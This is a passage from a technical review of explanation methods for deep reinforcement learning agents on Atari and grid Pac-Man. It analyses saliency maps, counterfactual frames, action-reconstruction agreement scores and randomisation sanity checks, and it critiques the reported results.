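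The comparison with no explanation may somewhat overstate the benefit of the new counterfactual frames. Each group began with 30 people, but the researchers excluded seven from the group given the new frames and none from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactual frames, and this could not apply to people who had none. The people who remained in the new-frame group may therefore have been more attentive.

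The frames did not help people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. That choice also requires knowing which strategy works best. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but hunting ghosts can earn more points. The frames also did not make people more satisfied with the explanations, and some people complained about visual errors in the pictures.

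Counterfactual frames take much more preparation than most saliency maps. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate generator, starting from 400,000 frames, though a trained generator needs only about a hundredth of a second per frame. The frames also don't always produce the intended action. When the researchers gave them to the agents, they did so in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for the older method's frames. This check repeated a single picture four times to fill the agent's input, which removed any sign of movement and may have caused some of the failures. Anyone with access to the agent can run the same check and discard the frames that fail.

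Septon, Huber and colleagues turned to another alternative, reward bars, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), because saliency maps had added so little in the earlier Pac-Man study. The bars come directly from the values the agent uses to choose its actions, but they require an agent designed to predict each type of reward separately, whereas a counterfactual generator can work with an existing agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists counterfactual states and saliency maps among the main approaches.

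### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

A viewer can't see what the network uses, so tends to judge a map by whether the bright areas make sense. The maps of the Pong agents that relied on their opponent's paddle looked sensible. A viewer might also mistake a faithful map for a bad one if it showed an agent relying on something odd.

Some tests of saliency methods also favor maps that match human judgment. Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, then scored each method by how well it matched their choices. SARFA scored highest. If Stockfish had chosen a move because of other pieces, a map that showed this correctly would have scored lower.

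An explanation can also help people without being accurate. The older counterfactual method helped people find the Space Invaders agent that could not see its ship, even though the later check found that the agent rarely took the intended action in the frames the method generated. To find the flaw, people only needed to notice that the ship stayed the same while other objects changed. They could have done so even if they were wrong about what the agent would do in the altered frames.

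Iyer and colleagues came close to measuring whether people can recognise a wrong map. In a separate task, their 40 participants watched a clip of Pac-Man and then saw three saliency maps. In half the trials, the maps came from a different clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants judged correctly whether the maps belonged to the clip in 61% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose with practice, from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, but they still often failed to tell whether the maps explained the play they had just watched.

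## How can attributions be turned into a predicted action?

A viewer who predicts an agent's next move from a saliency map is guessing, and it is hard to measure how often such guesses are right. Chen and colleagues replace the viewer with a fixed rule that assigns each feature the action it most supports, then predicts the agent's move by a vote across features. A program can apply this rule to thousands of frames and count how often the prediction matches the agent's actual move.

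They call such a rule an action reconstruction. Like the linear model in LIME, it is a simple stand-in for the network. They decided against LIME itself because it takes too much computation and its random perturbations can produce impossible states. Occlusion, which they do use, can also produce impossible states.

They set three requirements. User-invariance requires that the predicted action not depend on who asks for it, which rules out having a person infer it from an attribution map. Implementation-invariance requires that the same method work for any network architecture and training. Proportionality to reachability requires that features the agent can interact with soon count for more than remote ones.

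The last requirement came from looking at attribution maps. In Pac-Man, food and ghosts could get very high scores even when they were many steps away from the agent. Chen and colleagues wanted reconstructions that fit what players know about the game, so that users would find them convincing.

### An action for every feature

An ordinary attribution $g(s, f_a)_i$ scores feature $i$ for one action $a$, where $f_a$ is the network's output for that action. To get a behaviour-level attribution, a program computes this score for every action and keeps the action with the highest one:

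$$G(s)_i = \arg\max_a \, g(s, f_a)_i$$

The result is a list with one action per feature instead of one number. The colour of each pellet on the screen can then show west, north, east or south. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* uses "explaining behaviour" differently, to mean measuring how much each feature influences the probability of an action.

Chen and colleagues want the label to show what the agent would do if it "saw" that feature alone. But occlusion removes the feature from an otherwise complete frame, so the label describes the effect of adding the feature to the rest of the screen.

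Occlusion needs no extra passes through the network to produce the labels, because each pass already gives an output for every action. Gradient-based methods need a separate backward pass for each action, so integrated gradients takes 200 backward passes for four actions with the 50 steps that Chen and colleagues used.

The labels were compared on one Pac-Man frame, with only features within four steps of the agent shown. Occlusion and SARFA labelled all the food to the west "west" and all the food to the north "north". The three gradient-based methods labelled some food with a direction in which Pac-Man could not have eaten it. This makes occlusion look better, but only to a viewer who already assumes that the agent heads for nearby food.

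### What the highest score repairs and what it hides

Choosing the highest score removes any change that all the actions share. With occlusion on raw Q-values, the score splits into a change in state-value and a change in advantage:

$$g(s,f_a)_i = \big[V(s) - V(s_{-i})\big] + \big[A(s,a) - A(s_{-i},a)\big]$$

The first bracket is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action scores highest. This repair doesn't need a softmax, unlike the post-softmax score.

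But the label also discards the size of the score. At Pac-Man's corner, the Q-values were 12 for west, 11 for north and 2 for east. The table shows how much probability each action loses when a program erases one object (occlusion on the post-softmax scores). A negative number means the action becomes more probable.

| Erased | West | North | East | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far pellet | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | −0.0006 | West |
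| Near pellet | 0.46 | −0.46 | −0.0001 | West |
| Ghost to the east | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | West |

All three objects are labeled west. The near pellet determined the choice between west and north, while the far pellet's attributions were almost equal across actions, yet each counts as one full vote for west. A feature with no effect has the same attribution for every action, and many programs break such a tie by returning the first action on their list. If empty squares were also counted, they might all add votes for that action.

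The ghost's only effect is to make east worse. Erasing it lowers the probabilities of west and north in proportion to their original values, so west loses more because it started higher. The ghost is therefore labelled "west", which looks right because west leads away from it, but the same ghost would have been labelled "north" if north had been the most probable action. The argmax records only which action a feature supports most, so it cannot represent "anything but east".

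Equal votes also don't reflect how many points are at stake in Pac-Man. In the version described in *Week 1*, a course page from the Technical University of Denmark, eating a pellet earns 10 points and being eaten by a ghost loses 500. A ghost about to catch Pac-Man should therefore count as much as 50 pellets, but in an equal vote it counts no more than one.

### Does SARFA's second term still help?

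The post-softmax occlusion score is the same as SARFA's $\Delta p$, the fall in the action's probability when a feature is removed. The two methods therefore differ only in $K$, which lowers a feature's score for an action if removing the feature also changes the relative probabilities of the other actions.

When a map covers a single action, $K$ adds information about the alternatives. A behaviour-level attribution already scores and compares every action, and Chen and colleagues argue in the first version of their paper that this makes $K$ redundant for such attributions.

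The argument holds when removing a feature lowers the probability of only one action. That action has the only positive $\Delta p$, so $K$ cannot change the label as long as negative values count as zero. When two actions lose similar amounts of probability, $K$ can change the label. Suppose erasing a feature changes the probabilities of west, north and east from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.01 and 0.59. West loses 0.20 and north loses 0.19, so occlusion labels the feature "west". The SARFA scores are 0.303 for west and 0.306 for north, so SARFA labels it "north".

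Negative values of $\Delta p$ cause more trouble here than on an ordinary SARFA map. Probabilities sum to one, so any feature that lowers the probability of one action raises that of another. A program that scores every action will therefore repeatedly produce a negative $\Delta p$, for which Puri and colleagues give no rule. If the program applies the formula anyway, a small $K$ can make the score positive, and the program may label the feature with an action that the feature makes less likely.

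Chen and colleagues did find odd labels near the end of a game. SARFA and occlusion tended to agree while there was plenty of food in the maze, but when little remained, SARFA started to label nearby food with moves other than the one the agent made. They suspected that $K$ was dominating the score but could not explain why the amount of food mattered. Mishandled negative values could be the cause. Each remaining pellet probably has a larger effect when few are left, which would make both a small $K$ and a large negative $\Delta p$ more likely. Whatever the cause, $K$ seems to have made the labels in these frames worse rather than just being redundant.

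### Measuring reachability

Reachability is a function $r$ that gives each feature a non-negative number. Under the third requirement, features with higher reachability should count for more. But Chen and colleagues measure reachability with distances, so a low number means a feature is easy to reach.

| Game | Reachability $r$ of a feature | Features that vote in the main results |
|---|---|---|
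| Pac-Man | Horizontal plus vertical distance from Pac-Man | Food |
| Space Invaders | Straight-line distance from the player's ship | Invaders |
| Breakout | 1 plus the number of bricks between this brick and the paddle | Bricks |

Pac-Man moves at most one unit horizontally or vertically per step, so the distance in the table is the number of steps he would need in a maze without walls. In Space Invaders, the reasoning is that closer invaders are more dangerous. In Breakout, the ball bounces off the first brick it hits, so bricks behind others are harder to reach. Chen and colleagues call these measures the most intuitive choices but don't claim they are the best possible.

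Each measure leaves out something that players would consider. A pellet behind a thin wall may be two squares away, although Pac-Man needs a dozen steps to reach it. Delfosse and colleagues list mazes as a limitation of their object-based agents and suggest adding a path-finding method such as A*, which searches for a shortest route. The length of that route would be a better measure for Pac-Man too. In Breakout, the back row is the easiest to hit once the ball is behind the wall, but the measure still ranks it as the hardest.

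Which objects vote matters at least as much. In Breakout, the bricks vote but the ball does not, although a player moves the paddle mainly to meet the ball. In the main Pac-Man results, only the food votes, so the ghosts do not count toward the predicted move. Chen and colleagues also let the ghosts vote, but in separate reconstructions.

### Counting the votes

Local reconstruction takes a simple majority among the features within a distance $\lambda$:

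$$\hat f_\lambda(G(s)) = \arg\max_a \big|\{\, i : r(s)_i \le \lambda,\; G(s)_i = a \,\}\big|$$

The vertical bars mean the number of features in the set. To compare games, Chen and colleagues divide $\lambda$ by the largest possible distance, so it runs from 0 to 1. On the 20 by 11 grid, that distance is at most 29 steps, so a $\lambda$ of 0.1 covers roughly the nearest three steps.

Kernel reconstruction lets every feature vote but gives distant ones less weight:

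$$\hat f_k(G(s)) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, G(s)_i = a} e^{-r(s)_i^2}$$

The general formula subtracts a constant $b$ from the distance before squaring. Chen and colleagues set $b$ to 0, so the weight is greatest at distance 0 and decreases as the distance grows.

Suppose two pellets vote for west, at distances 1 and 2; one votes for north, at distance 2; and three vote for east, all at distance 5.

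| Action | Votes with $\lambda = 2$ | Votes with $\lambda = 5$ | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 2 | 2 | 0.37 + 0.02 = 0.39 |
| North | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| East | 0 | 3 | Almost 0 |
| Predicted move | West | East | West |

The labels are the same in all three columns, so the predictions differ only because the rules treat distance differently. The local rule needs a suitable $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues try many values and keep the one whose predictions best match the agent, which they interpret as "how far an agent sees into the future". The kernel rule needs no search, so it takes less computation, but it does not yield such a distance.

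The best $\lambda$ may be short because labels for remote features are unreliable, rather than because the agent ignores those features. These labels often depend on tiny differences, like the far pellet's 0.0005 in the corner example, so they may be close to random. Leaving them out would then improve the predictions even if the agent did use remote features to some extent.

The kernel's weights also fall steeply when distance is measured in squares. On a grid, there are at most 8 squares at distance 2 and 12 at distance 3. Even if every square beyond distance 1 held a pellet that counted toward east, their combined weight would be about 0.15, compared with 0.37 for one adjacent pellet that counted toward west. The kernel rule therefore mostly picks the direction of the nearest food, and pellets farther away only break ties.

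Since the formula has no scale parameter, the unit of distance can change the result. If a program divided the distances in the example by 29, the three eastern pellets would have a combined weight of 2.91 and the two western ones 1.99, so the kernel would predict east. If distances were measured in pixels, the weights would fall off even faster than in squares.

### What agreement measures

Agreement is the share of states in which the reconstructed action equals the action that the network rates highest:

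$$L(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_a Q(s,a) = \hat f(G(s))\Big]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. The first version of the paper called this measure λ-alignment. The second version renamed it and focused on action reconstruction, as the new title indicates.

The name and the idea of counting matches come from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. Their network stores 20 reference points for each action, each tied to a particular expected return, and a decoder turns each reference point into a picture. To test the pictures, they compared the current frame with every picture, calculated Q-values from the similarities, and counted how often the resulting action matched the agent's own. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so random guesses would match about 11% of the time.

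Annasamy and Sycara wrote that an agreement score of 80% to 90% would suggest the agent was memorising arrangements of objects seen in training. Chen and colleagues instead take high agreement to mean that the reconstruction explains the agent well. How to interpret a score therefore depends on the rule that produced it.

A method could also score 100% without explaining anything, by giving every feature the label of the agent's actual move. Post-softmax scores are slightly biased towards that label, because an action with a probability of 0.00003 has almost no probability to lose and so is very unlikely to become a feature's label. A feature that supports the agent's preferred move will usually get that move's label, even if it supports an unlikely move more strongly in raw Q-values. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues got higher agreement with post-softmax scores than with raw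 ones.

Chen and colleagues aimed to explain an agent's full behaviour, but agreement measures only whether the reconstruction matches the agent's top action. A match scores the same whether the agent was almost certain or nearly indifferent, and a mismatch scores the same whether the predicted action was a close second or a move that would have lost the game.

### Should nearby features count for more?

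To justify their distance measure, Chen and colleagues altered all the features at a given distance from Pac-Man at once and checked whether the network's preferred action changed. Over 6,000 states from 20 games, altering distant features very rarely changed it. This evidence comes from the network's responses rather than the game's rules, and it suggests that a high attribution score on a distant pellet is a poor guide to the next move.

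The test is weaker evidence about whether distant features matter together. Pellets in neighbouring squares can have the same effect, so altering all the food at distance 10 may not change Pac-Man's move if the food at distances 9 and 11 still draws him the same way. An experimenter would have to erase everything beyond a certain distance to find out. A feature can also make a move much less attractive without changing which move ranks first.

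Discounting gives a reason to expect distant features to have some influence on the agent's next move. With the grid agent's discount factor of 0.95, a reward 20 steps away keeps about 36% of its value. Wherever a single pellet is, moving towards it leaves the reward two steps closer than moving away would, so the pellet's influence on the next move should fall by only 5% per square of distance, whereas the kernel cuts a feature's weight by 95% between distance 1 and distance 2.

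If we weight the votes in the example by $0.95^r$ instead, west gets 1.85, north 0.90 and east 2.32, so the prediction switches to east. This weighting isn't necessarily right either, because Pac-Man cannot eat all the pellets at once and the network may never have learned to look that far ahead. But unlike the kernel, it follows from how the experimenters trained the agent.

Using distance also builds the explainer's assumptions about the game into the explanation. User-invariance means two people who run the same program get the same answer, but somebody still chose the distance measure, the voters and the weights, and agents do not always play the way that person expects. The Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied based their moves on the opponent's paddle, which is on the far side of the screen and can never be touched by the agent. A distance measure would have given that paddle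 little weight, and the reconstruction would have credited the move to the ball whenever the ball was closer.

The Pac-Man agent that Annasamy and Sycara tested also behaved unexpectedly, ignoring an extra pellet beside its usual route. Many of the pictures decoded from its reference points showed yellow blobs in various places, which they took to be remembered positions of Pac-Man. An agent like that would choose its moves mainly by its position in the maze, but Pac-Man's own figure does not count toward the predicted action. When Blüml and colleagues changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, all the deep agents they tested lost more of their performance than people did, as we would expect if the agents had tied their moves to one layout.

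The weights could instead come from the agent. The test with altered features already measures how often the preferred action changes at each distance, and those frequencies could replace the kernel. For Pong, an experimenter could measure them for each object instead of each distance, which would give the opponent's paddle a large weight. The reconstruction might be less convincing to someone who knows the game, but it would be more likely to reveal an agent that plays unexpectedly.

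## Which methods best reconstruct an agent's actions?

On a small grid version of Pac-Man, occlusion reconstructed the agent's moves far more often than gradient-based methods did. On Atari games it was usually the best method or close to it, but when it led, the margin was often only a few percentage points. Chen and colleagues, who ran these tests, call perturbation-based methods "significantly more suitable" for reconstructing actions than other methods. Their results support this for the grid version, and for Ms. Pac-Man under one of their two voting rules, but not for Atari games in general.

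### The games and the agents

The grid game is based on teaching software from the University of California, Berkeley, not on an Atari game. The agent was a small DQN with four actions. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on 7,419 frames from 30 matches.

The tests on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout used the A3C agents of Greydanus and colleagues, with 6,000 frames from 20 matches of each game. Attributions for the current frame leave out these agents' memory layer, which probably lowers the agreement any of these methods can reach. Another test used an attention-based DQN that also plays Ms. Pac-Man.

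In the Atari games, a program first had to find the objects used in the vote. It located food and invaders by template matching, and bricks by sliding a brick-sized window over the wall. In Breakout, it blanked all of a brick's pixels together, so the method used there was OC-N, though it is listed as OC-1 in the tables.

### The agreement scores

The first version of the paper left gradient-based methods out of the Atari tests. The second version's appendix has scores for all five methods. With local reconstruction, in which every feature within a distance $\lambda$ gets one vote, they were:

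| Game | Random guess | OC-1 | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Pac-Man | 25% | 66% | 52% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 11% | 40% | 34% | 33% | 38% | 32% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, attention-based agent | 11% | 32% | 33% | 27% | 26% | 30% |
| Space Invaders | 17% | 34% | 35% | 38% | 29% | 27% |
| Breakout | 25% | 46% | 34% | 44% | 30% | 38% |

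With kernel reconstruction, in which closer features count for more, they were:

| Game | Random guess | OC-1 | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Pac-Man | 25% | 68% | 65% | 27% | 27% | 29% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 11% | 32% | 31% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, attention-based agent | 11% | 31% | 27% | 17% | 16% | 13% |
| Space Invaders | 17% | 31% | 27% | 29% | 33% | 21% |
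| Breakout | 25% | 33% | 23% | 28% | 32% | 27% |

Chen and colleagues do not give the figures for random guessing, which are simply 100% divided by the number of actions in each game.

The main text has a shorter table with only the best score for each game, and it doesn't match the appendix. For local reconstruction, the main text lists 37% for Ms. Pac-Man, 39% for the attention-based agent and 34% for Space Invaders, while the appendix lists 40%, 33% and 38%. Chen and colleagues don't explain these differences, which are as large as many of the gaps between methods. The appendix also lists an average game score of 1,808 for the Breakout agent, although the highest possible score is 864. It lists 539 for the Space Invaders agent, so the two figures may be swapped.

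### How large is the lead?

On the grid, OC-1 beat the best gradient-based method by 36 points with local reconstruction and 39 with kernel reconstruction. The gradient-based methods did little better than random guessing.

The results differ for the three ordinary Atari agents. With local reconstruction, OC-1 was 2 points ahead of the best gradient-based method in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, and 4 points behind in Space Invaders. Picking the best of three gradient-based methods in each game favours the gradient-based methods, but the plain gradient alone averaged 38% over the three games, compared with 40% for OC-1. With kernel reconstruction, OC-1 led by 14 points in Ms. Pac-Man and by 1 in Breakout, and trailed by 2 in Space Invaders.

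SARFA is also perturbation-based, but with local reconstruction it did worse than the best gradient-based method in all three games. The results therefore favour occlusion rather than perturbation-based methods as a group. Part of OC-1's lead on the grid comes from explaining post-softmax scores instead of raw ones, which raised OC-1's agreement but made little difference to the gradient-based methods.

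The tables have no error bars. For a score $p$ measured on $n$ independent frames, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.6 points for a score of 40% on 6,000 frames. But successive frames of a game are nearly identical. If ten frames in a row contained only as much information as one, the standard error would be 2 points, as large as OC-1's lead in Ms. Pac-Man. The lead on the grid is far too big for this to matter, though all the grid scores come from a single trained agent.

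The local scores are also somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ with the highest agreement on the same frames they used to report agreement. They could have avoided this by choosing $\lambda$ on some matches and measuring agreement on others. The kernel rule had no distance to tune, so its scores are a fairer basis for comparison.

### Simple rules that might do as well

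Random guessing is easy to beat, because agents don't use all their actions equally often. If an agent moves right in 40% of frames, someone who always predicts "right" will score 40% without seeing any attribution. Chen and colleagues don't report how often their agents took each action.

They also didn't test a rule such as "move towards the nearest food". With the weights they chose, kernel reconstruction mostly follows the labels of the nearest food, so on the grid this rule might come close to 68% without using the network. "Repeat the last move" might also do well, since Pac-Man spends much of the game in corridors, where even a random choice between the two directions would be right about half the time.

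The labels do matter, because the gradient-based methods used the same food and weights and scored below 30%. But without comparing OC-1 to these simple rules, we can't tell how much its score reflects the network rather than the layout of the maze.

Agreement also treats actions as different when they have the same effect. In Ms. Pac-Man, "right" and "up-right" usually produce the same movement in a horizontal corridor. In Breakout, pressing the fire button does nothing once the ball is in play. A reconstruction that picks an equivalent action instead of the agent's own counts as a failure. This lowers the scores of all the methods on Atari games, perhaps by different amounts. An experimenter could fix this by running both actions in the game and counting them as equal if they lead to the same state.

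### Why gradients do badly on the grid

The plain gradient did no better than SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, although it uses only the actual frame. This counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation that those two methods did poorly because they rely on impossible inputs.

A more likely reason is that the grid marks a pellet as 1 and its absence as 0. The derivative describes the effect of changing a 1 to 0.99, a value the network never received in training. Its response to that tiny change may not resemble its response to losing the pellet. OC-1 changes the 1 to 0, as eating the pellet would, so the resulting input is similar to ones the network received in training.

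With image input, the gradient-based methods improved, especially when ghosts voted instead of food. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the richer input, since pixel values are not limited to 0 and 1 and the gradient can better reflect what matters in the picture. But the gap also narrowed because OC-1 got worse. To compare games with different numbers of actions, we can calculate how much of the possible improvement over random guessing each method achieved:

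$$\frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

With local reconstruction, OC-1 fell from 55% on the grid to about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, while SmoothGrad rose from 4% to 30%.

Image input may not be the only cause, because the Ms. Pac-Man agent also had a different training algorithm, more actions, a memory layer and different mazes. A clearer test would be to train the same kind of DQN twice on the Berkeley game, once with the grid as input and once with pictures of it.

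### An agent designed to be explained

The attention-based agent comes from Annasamy and Sycara. Their network compresses a frame into 256 numbers, $h(s)$, and compares these with the reference points $h_i^a$ that it stores for each action $a$. Each reference point has a fixed value $v_i$, usually between −25 and 25, and the Q-value is a weighted average of these values:

$$w_i^a = \frac{e^{h(s)\cdot h_i^a}}{\sum_j e^{h(s)\cdot h_j^a}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i^a v_i$$

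The weights $w_i^a$ are called attention weights. If 80% of the weight for "left" is on a reference point with a value of 10 and 20% is on one with a value of 5, the Q-value of "left" is 9.

Annasamy and Sycara used images decoded from the agent's reference points to predict its moves in Ms. Pac-Man. At best, their predictions matched the agent's moves 31% of the time with colour images and 20% with smaller greyscale ones.

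Both scores are above the 11% expected from random guessing, but Annasamy and Sycara also report that three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves. The most common action must therefore account for about 22% of moves or more. Always predicting that action would score higher than the greyscale pictures and come within about 9 points of the colour ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their reconstructions explain this kind of agent better than its own attention weights do. In their main text, the reconstructions score 39% and the attention weights 31%. In the appendix, however, the best local score is only 33%, and the best kernel score is 31%, no better than the attention weights.

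The two methods also use different information when predicting an action. The decoder's pictures are fixed once training ends, so the older method compares a new frame with 180 stored pictures. OC-1 runs the agent's network again for every object in the new frame, so we should expect it to predict that network's output more accurately.

The main advantage of action reconstruction is that it works on existing agents, whereas Annasamy and Sycara had to build and train a special network. When they increased the weight on redrawing frames accurately during training from 0.05 to 0.5, the pictures became clearer, but the agent's score in Ms. Pac-Man fell by about 45%.

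### Does the best λ show how far an agent "sees"?

Chen and colleagues interpret the best $\lambda$ as an agent's "perceptional horizon", the distance within which features affect its decisions. As a fraction of the largest possible distance, it was 0.15 on the grid, 0.27 for the ordinary Ms. Pac-Man agent and 0.58 for the attention-based Ms. Pac-Man agent. It was 0.01 in Space Invaders and 0.60 in Breakout.

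On the grid, 0.15 is about four steps. But kernel reconstruction relied almost entirely on the nearest food and still did slightly better than the best local rule. Food three or four steps away therefore adds little to the prediction, and the agent's "horizon" could equally be one or two steps.

The figure for Space Invaders is hard to make sense of. On a full-size Atari screen, 1% of the longest distance is less than three pixels, and an invader would have to be almost touching the player's ship to be that close. Either almost no invaders voted, or Chen and colleagues scaled the distances in a way they don't describe. Their explanation, that the agent only needs to eliminate the closest enemies, doesn't account for such a small figure.

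In Breakout, the distance is a count of bricks, so 0.60 includes roughly the front three of the six rows. Chen and colleagues take the high value as a sign that the agent aims for the thicker part of the wall. But a larger $\lambda$ also includes more bricks in the vote, which could improve the prediction by averaging out errors in their labels.

Training agents with different discount factors could test this interpretation. If the best $\lambda$ measures how far ahead an agent looks, it should be larger for agents that value distant rewards more. Chen and colleagues did not run this test.

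### Agreement during training

They used agreement to study how a Pac-Man agent learns. They trained four DQNs on the grid for different lengths of time, and these agents won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of their games in 100 test matches. For each agent, they calculated local reconstructions with OC-1, using the votes of only one kind of object at a time. They used an untrained network with random weights as a baseline.

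The agent that never won already had an agreement score for ghosts that was above the baseline and close to the better agents' scores. Chen and colleagues concluded that the agent first learns to survive by avoiding ghosts and only later learns to win by eating food. Agreement for scared ghosts, which Pac-Man can eat, increased with the win rate. They took this as a sign that the agent gradually learns to hunt them.

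This order is plausible, given how many points Pac-Man loses when caught. But the ghost's label is whichever action its presence supports most, even if that action leads towards the ghost, so an agent that ran into ghosts could have an equally high agreement score. With only a few ghosts, one or two labels decide the vote. Post-softmax labels also tend to favour the action the agent already prefers.

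A more direct test would measure how often each agent turns away from a nearby ghost and how long it survives. A win rate of 0% also doesn't show that an agent ignores food, because the agent could eat most of the pellets in every match and still lose.

### Running the agent on part of the frame

Newer methods predict actions without a vote or a distance measure. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a separate network, VisionMask, to produce a mask for each possible action, without changing the agent. The mask keeps some parts of the frame and replaces the rest with a constant value. Training favours small, smooth masks that preserve the agent's action. It also favours masks that bring the agent closer to choosing all actions with equal probability when it receives only the removed parts.

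They then ran the agent on masked frames and counted how often it took its original action. They also calculated recall: for each action, the share of frames in which the agent had chosen that action and chose it again after masking, averaged over the actions. For a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, the results were:

| Method | Same action after masking | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 98% | 87% |
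| RISE | 93% | 56% |
| LIME | 85% | 17% |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 46% | 22% |
| SARFA | 42% | 19% |

LIME's two scores show that a single agreement figure can mislead. With nine actions, masks that made the agent choose the same action in every frame would have an average recall of only 11%. LIME's recall was not much higher, so its 85% agreement probably comes mostly from one very common action. The agreement scores of Chen and colleagues could hide the same problem, because the paper doesn't report results for each action separately.

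VisionMask was trained for this test, which gave it an advantage. The other maps were not designed as masks, which may partly explain the low scores for blur and SARFA. It is more likely that these two methods' maps had low values over much of the screen, so most of the picture disappeared. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the two methods marked almost all the pixels as important, but masks that kept almost everything should rarely have changed the agent's action.

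Each test also used the mask for the action the agent had already chosen. VisionMask therefore shows which parts of a frame are enough to reproduce a known action. Someone who did not know the action would not know which of the nine masks to use.

### Predicting actions with a second network

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to predict a player's action from a small part of the input. They studied DQN-type agents and four human players in six Atari games. An encoder turned the last four frames into a 21 by 21 grid with 32 numbers at each position. One network selected which positions to keep, and another predicted the action from what remained. During training, they filled the removed positions with parts of other frames, which pushed the selecting network towards a clear choice between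 keeping and removing each position.

The predictor needed between 2.4% of positions in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, and 11.2% in Ms. Pac-Man to reach 97% of the highest accuracy for the agents' actions. It needed fewer positions for human players than for agents in every game except Enduro. For human players in Ms. Pac-Man, it needed 6.6%.

These figures probably make the task look somewhat easier than it is. Krauss and Yairi tested the predictor on frames from the same games they had used for training, so some test frames closely resembled training frames. They also warn that the network choosing the positions sees the whole frame, so the parts it removes can still affect the prediction. For example, it could keep positions on the left whenever the agent is about to go left, and the pattern alone would reveal the action.

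The rule that combines features can also be fitted to data instead of being a simple vote. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends a method that explains a policy with a regression based on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over different combinations of the other features. The extension is meant for larger inputs and more actions than the original method, which handled only small inputs and two actions.

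A separate predictor can be accurate and still rely on different features from the agent. If a Pong agent bases its moves on its opponent's paddle, a predictor that uses the ball instead would predict those moves correctly in nearly every normal game. Its mistakes would appear only when someone froze the opponent.

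## Do perturbation methods reflect what the network uses?

A rule can predict an agent's moves from the wrong features, so agreement scores can't establish fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the network uses. Two other tests address fidelity more directly. The sanity check scrambles the network's weights and checks whether the saliency map changes. The insertion test covers the whole frame, uncovers the highest-scoring pixels first, and measures how quickly the output recovers.

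Huber and colleagues ran both tests in their 2022 benchmark of five perturbation-based methods: occlusion, blurring, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They trained a DQN agent on each of four games and used 1,000 frames per game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders well but played Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly.

### Randomising the network

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed the sanity check for image classifiers in 2018. The experimenter computes a map with the trained network, then replaces the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output layer, until the whole network is random. After each replacement, the experimenter recomputes the map for the same frame. If the map hardly changes, it mostly reflects the picture, such as the edges of objects, rather than what the network has learned.

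Huber and colleagues measured the maps' similarity by the ranking of the pixels, the structure of small windows, and the direction of edges. Pairs of random maps had average similarities below 0.04 on all three measures. They compared each new map with both the original and its negative and kept the higher similarity, so a map that only changed sign counted as unchanged.

Maps from occlusion, SARFA and RISE changed a lot when the network was randomized. LIME's maps stayed similar only in their edges, which is probably harmless because the borders between LIME's superpixels don't depend on the network.

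The blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was random, although that layer turns the network's internal representation into Q-values. Using black spots instead of blurred ones made little difference. The method's score combines the changes in all the outputs. When the researchers used the change in the chosen action's Q-value instead, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

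A short calculation suggests why. Write $\Delta h$ for the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and $W$ for the weights of the output layer. The Q-values then change by $W\Delta h$, and the original score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W \Delta h \rVert^2$$

With $n$ actions and output weights drawn independently at random with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is $\tfrac{1}{2} n\sigma^2 \lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$. A blur that strongly disturbs the hidden layer therefore tends to get a high score whatever the output weights are. The change in a single Q-value can be positive or negative, depending on the weights.

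Huber and colleagues credit the improvement to focusing on one action. But their new score also keeps the sign of the Q-value change instead of squaring it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two modifications. Testing a score that squares the change in the chosen action's Q-value would show which modification matters.

The blur method found the planted hint pixels in the experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, so its maps can still be useful. Even a method that passes the sanity check can highlight the wrong object, because the check shows only that the method's maps depend on the network's weights.

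### Uncovering the frame

The insertion test starts by replacing every pixel in a frame with a filler, such as black. The program restores the 84 pixels with the highest scores, about 1.2% of the frame, and records the network's output. It repeats this with the next 84 pixels, and so on until the frame is complete. If the highest-scoring pixels drive the output, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large.

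A deletion test instead starts with the full frame and removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Huber and colleagues left this test out because it is too similar to how perturbation-based methods make their maps.

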